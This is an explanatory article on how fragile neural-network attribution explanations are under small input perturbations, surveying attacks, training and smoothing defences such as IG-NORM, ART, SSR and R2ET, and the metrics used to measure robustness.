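# Testing the robustness of explanations across network architectures and data types

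## What makes an explanation robust or fragile?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into a label or a probability through a long series of calculations that people cannot readily interpret, so researchers compute explanations of individual predictions. The most common kind, attribution, scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its importance to the prediction. An attribution is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. It is fragile if a change too small to notice can reorder the scores. Work published since 2017 has shown that many attributions are fragile. Most experiments with defences, which are changes to the training, the network or the explanation method meant to make attributions more robust, date from 2019 to 2024.

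For an image, the attribution is usually a heat map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a pathology image that a model labels malignant. A doctor may use the map to choose where to take a biopsy, and would have good reason to worry if the map for a visually identical image, also labelled malignant, highlighted different tissue.

An attribution for a text gives each word a score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out examples. In one post, the words that drove the label included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that couldn't be seen from the accuracy figure.

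In a loan application, the features are columns such as income and savings. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among groups of related columns, and reports the groups with the largest shares. If a trivial change in one column reordered the shares, two applicants with almost the same finances could both be refused but given different reasons.

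### Explanation methods and network types

Seven explanation methods recur in the experiments. The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, in other words how fast the score would move if that feature moved a little. It has a known blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. An input on the flat part gets a gradient of zero, although the feature produced the whole rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, for example), averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

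score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, typically 10 to 50 of them. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, weights the feature maps of a late layer by the gradient of the class score and sums them into a coarse heat map. Attention maps show the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different words or image patches.

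LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on any kind of model. LIME makes altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. Its coefficients are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features can be added.

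Reasonable explanation methods can disagree even without an adversarial attack. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. A robustness score therefore always applies to a particular pair of model and explanation method.

The models fall into five types. In a multilayer network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A graph network updates each node, such as an atom in a molecule, with information from its neighbours. A transformer combines every word or image patch with all the others, using weights that it computes for each input. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. It is not a neural network and has no useful gradient,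 so explaining it requires methods that don't need one, such as LIME and SHAP.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attribution attack is a search for a small input change that alters the attribution as much as possible without altering the predicted class. Write I(x) for the attribution of input x, and d for the change. The attacker solves:

maximise the distance between I(x) and I(x + d)
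subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε and class(x + d) = class(x)

In their 2024 conference paper *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues state the problem in this form and measure d by its Euclidean length. Ghorbani and colleagues instead capped the change in each pixel separately. Researchers also measure the distance between attributions in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

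The paper by Ghorbani and colleagues appeared in 2017 and was published at a conference in 2019. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit it with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods; their survey also covers attacks that alter the model instead of the input. One version of the 2017 attack targets the k most important pixels. At each of 300 steps, it changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the combined importance of those k pixels, limiting each pixel's total change to ε. It then returns the image with the most altered attribution among those that kept the original label.

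The test ran SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three explanation methods tested. The directed search changed the explanations far more than the noise did, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to it. The noise result matters outside security because ordinary cameras add noise.

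An attacker can also choose what the new explanation map will look like. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog until its explanation map matched that of a cat. Their search minimised the distance to the target map plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. They ran it on 100 images for each of six explanation methods with VGG-16, a convolutional network. No image changed class, and the output typically changed by around 0.001. Results were comparable on three more networks, but these were also convolutional, so the experiment does not show how transformers or graph networks would behave.

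### Curvature

For the plain gradient, the cause of fragility is input curvature: how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. To first order,

I(x + d) = I(x) + H(x)d

where H(x) is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the score of feature i changes as feature j changes. In a linear model H is zero everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every input and no attack can move it.

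The function f = x₁ × x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁), shows the effect with only two features. At the input (1.00, 1.05), the output is 1.05 and the gradient is (1.05, 1.00), so feature 1 ranks first. Moving the input to (1.05, 1.00) leaves the output at 1.05 but changes the gradient to (1.00, 1.05), so feature 2 ranks first. In the formula, H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere and d is (0.05, −0.05), so Hd is (−0.05, 0.05), which exactly matches the change in the scores.

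Chen, Guo and colleagues prove that two features keep their order as long as the length of d is less than the gap between their scores divided by the largest difference between their rows of H near the input. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and the rows differ by a vector of length 1.41, so the safe distance is about 0.035. The move above was twice that long, at 0.071, and the scores tie halfway along it, at (1.025, 1.025). A ranking is therefore safer when the gap is wider or the curvature is lower, and defences train models to widen the gap, lower the curvature, or both.

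The number of input features also affects how fragile an explanation is. Ghorbani and colleagues study a single unit, g(w·x), and shift every feature by ε in the direction that changes the gradient most. The relative change in the gradient is then proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000, so the same shift per pixel makes the relative change ten times as large. A single unit can't account for changes in the ranking of features, because all its scores grow or shrink by the same factor, and changing their order requires a more complex function. The same attacks did less damage on the small images of CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which is consistent with the analysis, although the networks also differed.

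ReLU, the unit in most image networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and its gradient jumps whenever the input crosses a kink. The formula misses these jumps because the Hessian is zero on every piece, so it would wrongly suggest that the network is immune. The zero Hessian also stalls the attacker's search, so Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both searched on a copy of the network with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and then used the altered image against the original network.

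Softplus has a setting β that controls how sharp the bend is. For networks that use it, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction between two inputs is at most the product of β, a constant that depends on the weights, and the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output. A lower β therefore guarantees a tighter limit. The limit describes the worst case, so a network with a high limit may still be robust at some inputs. The proof covers only the gradient. For explanations that pass relevance backwards through the layers by other rules, the evidence that smoothing helps comes from experiments.

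### Robustness is not faithfulness

Both gradients in the two-feature example are correct, because each describes exactly how f responds to its features at that input. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their attacked images, arguing that the explanation method works correctly at both inputs and that the network is fragile.

Robustness is separate from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relies on. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that research on language models often confuses the two. A program that printed the same heat map for every photograph would be perfectly robust but useless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, show that this "vacuous constant explanation" is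 the best possible one if low sensitivity is the only goal. They also argue that where the model's output changes quickly with its input, a faithful attribution has to change too, and forcing it to stay the same makes it less accurate.

An explanation can, however, become more robust and more faithful to the model at the same time. Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the plain gradient on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The largest change in the explanation under small input changes fell from 0.86 to 0.23. Infidelity, the error in using the explanation's scores to predict how the output responds to larger changes, also fell, from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, smoothing Integrated Gradients lowered infidelity only from 16.03 to 15.90. Moderate smoothing can improve both measures, but the accompanying theorem guarantees this only under certain conditions on the model and the amount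 of smoothing.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation (2026)* argues that robust explanations should generally lead towards faithful ones, since without robustness several conflicting accounts of the same behaviour can coexist. The constant heat map shows that this does not hold for every method. It is more believable as a tendency among methods that already compute their scores from the model.

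Faithfulness is hard to check because common measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues prove. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", either of which is enough for a negative label, and an explanation names only "awful". The explanation passes a test that keeps only the named word, because the label stays negative. It fails a test that deletes the named word, because "dreadful" remains and the label doesn't change. A defence that preserves faithfulness on one measure may therefore lose it on another.

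In this literature, stability can also mean that an explanation stays the same for a given input when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* shows that if two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each retrained model, stable across all of them and free of ties. That result does not limit explanation robustness as defined here, which holds the model fixed.

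### Robustness gain and accuracy retention

A linear model has a perfectly robust gradient, but few people would replace a good image classifier with one. Any comparison of defences therefore needs two quantities. One is robustness gain, which is the defended model's robustness score minus the undefended model's under the same attack and metric. The undefended model is the same network trained in the ordinary way. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, show a photograph of a windflower that their networks label correctly before and after an attack. In the undefended model, 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack. In two defended models, 58.8% and 60.1% did, a gain of 58.7 and 60.0 percentage points on that one image.

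Accuracy retention compares the defended model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered test inputs, with the undefended model's. The difference is given in percentage points, so a defended model that scores 87% where the undefended one scored 90% has lost three points.

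## How do the defences work?

Most defences change how the network learns. In an ordinary training update, the computer runs a batch of inputs through the network (a forward pass) and computes the loss, a number that is high when the correct labels get low probabilities. It then works back through the layers to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight (a backward pass) and moves each weight a small step to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. This update takes one forward and one backward pass, and most defences need more passes.

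### Training against attribution change

The most direct defence attacks the attribution during training and penalises the network for the damage. Chen, Wu and colleagues built Robust Attribution Regularization (2019) this way. Their first objective, IG-NORM, is:

minimise the average of ℓ(x, y) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss for input x with label y, the maximum is over all altered inputs x′ within ε of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In this formula, Integrated Gradients follows a path from the original image to the altered one instead of starting from a black baseline, and it divides up the change in the loss instead of the class score. IG(x, x′) therefore lists how much each pixel's alteration contributed to that change. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel.

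The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, moves the loss inside the maximum:

minimise the average of max [ℓ(x′, y) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

The network now learns from the altered input's loss as well, which also protects the predicted label.

Each update has an attack step and a gradient step. The attack step starts from a random point near the image and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the maximised term, bringing the altered image back whenever it moves further than ε from the original. This search, called projected gradient descent, took 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on colour photographs. The gradient step holds the altered image fixed, differentiates the objective with respect to the weights and updates them.

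The attack step takes the most computation. Chen, Wu and colleagues approximated Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points on the path, using 50 points in the gradient step but only 5 or 10 in the attack step to save time. Even so, the attack on a single MNIST image needs 400 gradients per update, and the algorithm has to differentiate each of them again. The defended model also trained on MNIST for 100,000 updates, compared with 25,000 for the undefended model. The penalty strength needs tuning because training fails to converge if it is too high and the attributions gain little robustness if it is too low.

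Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that IG-NORM penalises a given change equally on every pixel and considers only the correct class. They add two penalties. The first uses each pixel's original score A and its change ΔA. It is |ΔA| where the change works against the sign of the original score and |A × ΔA| where it reinforces the score, so the same rise is penalised more on an important pixel. The weakness of this weighting is that a pixel that climbs from 0.01 to 0.61 overtakes one at 0.50 but adds only 0.006 to the penalty. The second penalty, which may help with this, pushes the correct class's map to concentrate on a few pixels and the map of the most likely wrong class to spread evenly over the image.

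FAR, a framework that Ivankay and colleagues published in 2020, is a defence of the same kind. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, list it with Robust Attribution Regularization among the defences that add an explicit penalty to the training loss.

ART, the method of Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, takes a less direct route. Write g(x) for the gradient of the correct class's score. If g(x) resembles x and g(x′) resembles x′, then g(x) and g(x′) must resemble each other, because x and x′ are almost the same image. For changes d no longer than ε, the triangle inequality gives:

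max ‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + d) − (x + d)‖ + ε

Making the gradient resemble the image therefore limits how much an attack can change the gradient. ART measures this resemblance by cosine distance D, which compares the patterns of two maps and ignores their overall scale. Its triplet loss uses the image x, the gradient g_y for the correct class, and the gradient g_w for the highest-scoring wrong class.

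L = log(1 + exp(D(g_y, x) − D(g_w, x)))

The loss is 0.69 when both gradients are equally close to the image and falls to 0.55 when the correct class's gradient is closer by 0.3.

An ART update first adds random noise to the image, then uses several steps of projected gradient descent to raise the triplet loss as far as possible within ε. It then computes both gradients at the altered image, adds λL to the ordinary classification loss there, and updates the weights to reduce the total.

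The inequality doesn't fully justify this loss. L also falls when the wrong class's gradient moves away from the image and the correct class's gradient stays the same, which doesn't tighten the limit on attribution change. Sarkar and colleagues make the more practical objection that making the map resemble the image draws the attribution away from the object if the object is darker than its surroundings or there are bright pixels elsewhere in the picture.

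### Why second derivatives cause trouble

A gradient attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. To penalise changes in it, the training algorithm must differentiate it again, with respect to the input during the attack and with respect to the weights during the update. This requires keeping the intermediate results of both the forward and backward passes in memory. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that explicit penalties made training about four times slower.

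ReLU's zero Hessian stalls the search during training, just as it stalls an attacker's search. Softplus solves this in principle, but its second derivative peaks at β/4 at the centre of the bend and fades quickly on either side. At β = 100, the peak is 25, but the value is below 0.01 at a distance of 0.1. A high β therefore produces rare, very large signals, while a low β noticeably changes the function the network computes. Singh and colleagues compromise by using softplus for the triplet loss and ReLU for the classification loss.

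Depth makes matters worse. Take a chain of L layers with one unit each, where every layer has slope a and curvature c. By the chain rule, the first derivative of the whole chain is a^L. The second derivative is:

c × a^(L−1) × (a^L − 1)/(a − 1)

With a = 1.2 and c = 1, going from 10 layers to 20 multiplies the first derivative by about 6 (from 6 to 38) and the second by about 45 (from 134 to about 5,960). Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a penalty built on second derivatives can vary widely in a deep network whose ordinary gradients are still manageable.

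The results for IG-NORM fit this account. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that training became very unstable as they made the networks deeper. Even with a small network on MNIST, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was around 1. More accurate calculation didn't reliably help. Top-k overlap fell from 71.4% to 59.7% when the number of points on the path in the gradient step rose from 50 to 100. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are the cause, but they say the architectures may also be unsuited to robust attribution, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

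### Lowering the curvature

Another group of defences dispenses with the attack during training and lowers input curvature instead.

The simplest defence replaces ReLU throughout the network with softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)) for an input z, with a low β. Training updates work as before and need no extra passes. ReLU can also be replaced after training, but then the weights no longer fit the network. At z = 0, ReLU gives 0 while softplus gives 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.69 for β = 1, and these differences accumulate from layer to layer. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that replacing ReLU after training can ruin accuracy. They also point out that vision transformers normally use a smooth activation function already, so it is unclear what they would gain from this defence.

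Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update and adds almost no computation. It lowers curvature because the Hessian depends on the size of the weights. For a single unit g(w·x), the Hessian is g″(w·x) times the matrix wwᵀ, so halving the weights divides the matrix by four. The effect is indirect because weight decay shrinks all weights, whether or not they contribute to curvature.

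A more targeted approach adds the size of the Hessian to the loss. Computing the whole matrix is rarely feasible, because a 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 input values, which gives a Hessian with about 23 billion entries. In 2024 experiments, Chen, Guo and colleagues computed it exactly only for tables, which had 16 to 28 columns. For larger inputs, they estimated its size by finite differences. They computed the gradient at x and at a nearby point, then measured how much it changed.

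In the earlier example of x₁ × x₂, the move and the resulting change in the gradient both have length 0.071, so the estimated curvature in that direction is 1. A single measurement like this can miss strong curvature in other directions.

An update with this penalty computes the gradient at both points, adds λ times the estimated curvature to the classification loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. According to Chen, Guo and colleagues, this adds two backward passes.

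Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the worst direction instead. To first order, a change of length δ moves the gradient by at most δ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, ignoring its sign. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), minimises:

average of ℓ(x, y) + β × s × (largest eigenvalue of H̃)

where s brings the eigenvalue to the same scale as the loss. H̃ is the Hessian of the loss, which isn't zero even in a ReLU network, because the step that turns class scores into probabilities is itself curved. Between kinks it equals:

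H̃ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Here p lists the class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and W holds the gradient of every class score. H̃ has one row and column per input value, but its largest eigenvalue equals that of a much smaller matrix with one row and column per class. For CIFAR-10, the smaller matrix is 10 × 10 instead of 3,072 × 3,072.

In each update, SSR computes p in a forward pass and W in backward passes, finds the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix, adds it to the loss and updates the weights. It does not search for an altered image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 0.18 hours with SSR, 0.24 with adversarial training using a 30-step search, and 0.44 with IG-NORM. SSR therefore took a quarter less time than adversarial training, but this saving would probably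 shrink or disappear on a task with hundreds of classes, because W contains one gradient per class.

The formula also leaves out the jumps in the gradient at ReLU kinks, and its value falls as the network grows more confident. With two classes, the middle factor is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. Some of the fall in the penalty during training may therefore come from higher confidence rather than a smoother network.

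### Keeping the ranking

People usually look at the few features with the highest scores, and two maps can differ in those features even when the distance between them is small. Chen, Guo and colleagues illustrate this with two altered explanations of a loan decision. The one closer to the original kept only two of the top three features, while the more distant one kept all three. In an image example, the closer map kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92%.

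Their defence, R2ET, therefore protects the ranking. It starts from a quantity they call thickness: the gap between the scores of two features, averaged over the straight paths from the input to many altered inputs. Computing thickness during training would take two backward passes for every point on every path. R2ET uses a lower bound instead. For features i and j, with scores Iᵢ and Iⱼ and Hessian rows Hᵢ and Hⱼ,

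thickness ≥ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) − (ε/2)‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

The training objective contains one term for the gap and one for the curvature:

minimise the average of ℓ(x, y) − λ₁ × (sum of the gaps Iᵢ − Iⱼ) + λ₂‖H(x)‖

The sum pairs every top-k feature i with every feature j outside the top k. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and k = 50, that makes 36,700 pairs, but the algorithm doesn't have to compute each one separately. Each top-k score appears in 734 pairs with a plus sign, and each other score appears in 50 pairs with a minus sign, so one weighted sum of the gradient gives the same result.

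A training update runs as follows:

1. Compute the classification loss in a forward pass.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the input, and take the weighted sum using the top-k features from the previous iteration.
3. Compute the gradient at a nearby point and estimate the size of the Hessian from the difference.
4. Combine the three terms and update the weights.

Chen, Guo and colleagues report that their method needs two extra backward passes in total, compared with around 40 search steps per image in typical adversarial training. They also prove that, to first order, the objective is equivalent to training against an adversary who tries to close the gaps. Setting λ₁ to zero gives the plain Hessian penalty, and setting λ₂ to zero gives a variant that only widens the gaps and needs less compute. Another variant uses only the k pairs with the smallest gaps, which are the most likely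 to swap.

Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. A network could widen every gap by doubling all its gradients, but this would also double the curvature, so the ranking would be no safer. The Hessian term discourages this. In the variant without that term, only the classification loss limits the gradients. Neither term assesses the quality of the ranking. R2ET preserves the network's ranking from the previous iteration, so it can make a poor explanation stable as easily as a good one.

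### Ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training predates the work on attribution attacks, and its purpose is to protect predictions. For each training image, projected gradient descent looks for the small change that raises the classification loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image:

minimise the average of max ℓ(x′, y)

The search needs only first derivatives, which makes it more stable than IG-NORM, but each search step takes a forward and a backward pass. An update with a 40-step search takes about 41 times as much computation as an ordinary update, and one with a 7-step search takes about 8 times as much. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version that takes only two forward and two backward passes in total.

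Chen, Wu and colleagues show that this objective is a special case of their own, although it has no term for explanations. The Integrated Gradients scores along the path from x to x′ add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). If λ is 1 and a plain sum replaces the sum of absolute values in IG-NORM, their objective becomes ℓ(x) + ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), which equals ℓ(x′). The plain sum gives weaker protection because opposite contributions cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the total is 0 in adversarial training and 6 in IG-NORM.

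For a one-layer network the two objectives coincide. The worst possible change pushes every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the contributions are positive and nothing cancels. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks.

Wang and colleagues give another reason. Adversarial training roughly amounts to penalising the length of the loss gradient. The distance between two gradients can't exceed the sum of their lengths, so if all gradients near an image are short, an attack can't change them much. But this only limits the absolute change, and a ranking depends on relative sizes. Changing a gradient from (0.011, 0.010) to (0.010, 0.011) moves it by only 0.0014 but reverses the order. Adversarial training should therefore help, but a defence aimed at attributions could do better.

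A network with very stable attributions must also have stable class scores if the attributions add up to the class score. Singh and colleagues show that, for such attributions, the class score can't change by more than the total absolute change in the attribution.

Chen, Guo and colleagues object to adversarial training in general because the network learns to resist the attack used in training, and attackers can respond with a stronger one. The objection applies equally to IG-NORM and ART, which also train the network on altered images found by a particular search.

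### A larger learning rate

The newest of these defences uses a high learning rate instead of an extra loss term. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue in a May 2026 preprint that a high learning rate alone lowers input curvature, an effect they call implicit curvature regularization. Each update is the same as in ordinary training, with one forward and one backward pass, and only the learning rate needs tuning.

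Suppose the loss, as a function of one weight w, is a valley ½aw², where a is its curvature. The gradient is aw, so an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηa)w. If ηa is greater than 2, every update overshoots the bottom and lands further from it. Training can therefore settle only in valleys where a is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Training near this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability, tends to end up in flatter valleys.

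Explanations depend on curvature with respect to the inputs, which is a different quantity. The two are related because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs. For a single unit g(w·x), the curvature with respect to the weights is g″ times the squared length of x, and the curvature with respect to the input is g″ times the squared length of w. Dividing one by the other gives:

input curvature = weight curvature × ‖w‖²/‖x‖²

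If a higher learning rate lowers the weight curvature, it also lowers the input curvature, unless the weights grow enough relative to the inputs to cancel the effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this for whole networks, and one of their assumptions rules out such growth. They also assume that training is close to convergence and that the loss has continuous second derivatives, which isn't strictly true of ReLU networks. They call the framework idealised, and for practical networks the evidence for the method comes from experiments, mainly with a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

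Some methods can also search explicitly for flat valleys. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the update from there, which takes two forward and two backward passes. A high learning rate avoids the extra passes, but too high a rate makes training unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the benefit often does not extend to attention maps in standard transformers.

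### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing changes the explanation without changing the network. Wang and colleagues show that SmoothGrad's exact average, over all possible noisy copies of the input, is the gradient of the network blurred with Gaussian noise. Blurring rounds off kinks and narrow ridges, so the gradient changes more slowly. If the output never exceeds F in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the input by a distance δ moves the exact average by at most 2Fδ/σ², so doubling σ cuts this limit to a quarter.

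The same paper proposes Uniform Gradient, which draws the copies evenly from a fixed range around the input instead of from a bell curve. Both methods used 50 copies in the experiments, so each explanation took 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with one of each for the plain gradient. Smoothing requires no extra training, which makes it the obvious choice for someone who can't retrain a model. However, a service that explains millions of predictions would have to repeat the extra computation for each one, whereas a training defence requires it only once.

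Fifty copies only approximate the exact average, so the limit doesn't strictly hold for the computed map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can also target the average, though this takes more computation. Because the map describes the blurred network, too much noise may hide details that the real network relies on.

### Costs compared

| Defence | What it changes | Extra cost | Retraining needed? |
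|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM | Adds a penalty on attribution change under attack | 7 to 40 search steps per update, each with second derivatives at 5 or 10 points | Yes |
| ART | Aligns the gradient with the image | Several search steps per update, with second derivatives | Yes |
| Softplus | Replaces ReLU | None | Not strictly, but accuracy can collapse without it |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights | Almost none | Yes |
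| Hessian penalty | Adds estimated curvature to the loss | Two backward passes per update | Yes |
| SSR | Adds the largest eigenvalue to the loss | One gradient per class at each update, plus second derivatives | Yes |
| R2ET | Widens score gaps and lowers curvature | Two backward passes per update | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Trains on inputs altered to raise the loss | One forward and one backward pass per search step | Yes |
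| Implicit curvature regularization | Raises the learning rate | None per update | Yes |
| SmoothGrad, Uniform Gradient | Averages the explanation over noisy copies | About 50 times the cost of a plain gradient, for every explanation | No |

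## How is the robustness of an explanation measured?

Testing any of these defences requires measuring how much an explanation changed. Let a be the attribution of the original input and b the attribution of the altered one, each a list of n scores. Some metrics compare how the two lists rank the features, while others compare the scores themselves.

### The metrics

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that are still among the top k after the attack:

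top-k overlap = |top-k(a) ∩ top-k(b)| / k

It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores both the order within the top k and everything below it.

Kendall's rank correlation covers the whole ranking. It takes every pair of features and checks whether both attributions put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's correlation usually runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead describes it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. If 90% of the pairs agree, the usual formula gives 0.8 and this version gives 0.9.

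Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks. Chen, Wu and colleagues switched to Kendall's correlation because Spearman's was often too high for maps that looked different. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) gives figures for both. When random noise was added to photographs of flowers, Spearman's correlation averaged 0.96 and Kendall's 0.83.

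Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures whether they point the same way:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching scores and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

The local Lipschitz ratio divides this distance by the size of the input change d:

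‖I(x + d) − I(x)‖ / ‖d‖

The reported score is usually the largest ratio found near x. For the plain gradient, this is the same calculation as the finite-difference estimate of input curvature. Wang and Kong (2023) prove in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* that if the attribution changes linearly near x, the ratio can't exceed the largest singular value of the attribution's matrix of derivatives, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. For the plain gradient, this is the eigenvalue limit that SSR is based on.

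The 2026 experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues use a score based on the angle α between the two attributions. They scale both to length 1 and take the distance between them:

‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖ = 2 sin(α/2)

The score is 0 if the direction hasn't changed and 2 if it has reversed. A right angle gives 1.41, which is also the maximum for maps without negative values. An undefended ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, averaged 0.61, equivalent to an angle of about 36 degrees. The square of the score equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so the score always ranks two altered versions of the same attribution in the same order as cosine similarity does.

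### A worked comparison

Suppose two defended models each use six features, with the same original scores of (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.45, 0.2, 0.1). An attack on the first model lowers the third score to 0.44 and raises the fourth to 0.51 (version A). An attack on the second lowers only the first score, to 0.6 (version B). For the Lipschitz ratio, assume that both input changes have length 0.1.

| Metric | Version A | Version B | More robust |
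|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 2/3 | 3/3 | B |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 | Tie |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.98 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 0.085 | 0.30 | A |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0.85 | 3.0 | A |
| Angle-based score | 0.063 | 0.19 | A |

As in the loan example from Chen, Guo and colleagues, the version closer to the original loses one of the top three features, while the more distant one keeps all three. Each version reverses exactly one of the 15 pairs of features, so Kendall's correlation is (14 − 1)/15 for both, even though the closer version has its swap in the middle of the ranking and the other has it at the top.

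The choice of metric can therefore reverse a ranking of defences, and so can the choice of k. With k = 1, version A keeps the most important feature and version B loses it, which reverses their ranking for k = 3. With k = 2, both versions score 100%.

Top-1,000 overlap and Kendall's correlation can rank the same two training methods in opposite orders. On the Flower dataset, Chen, Wu and colleagues measured a higher overlap for IG-NORM than for ordinary adversarial training (64.7% versus 55.9%) but a lower correlation (0.759 versus 0.778). They found the same reversal on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, with overlaps of 59.2% versus 46.1% and correlations of 0.617 versus 0.625.

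The paper claims that its models consistently have more robust attributions than adversarially trained ones. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM on both metrics and all four datasets, but IG-NORM is better on all four only in top-k overlap. The differences in correlation are small, so IG-NORM and adversarial training may perform equally well on that metric.

The right metric depends on how the explanation is used. A lender that reports the three main reasons for a refusal needs the top three to stay the same, even if the exact scores change. Someone looking at a heat map sees the relative brightness of every region, which cosine similarity reflects better than overlap among the top features does.

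### Which inputs and which changes count

An explanation of the label "dog" should differ from an explanation of the label "cat", so a change in the attribution indicates fragility only if the prediction stays the same. Wang and Kong include this condition in their definition of the worst case, as in the attack problem described earlier. Without it, the attacker would have more changes to choose from, and the limit Wang and Kong can prove would be looser.

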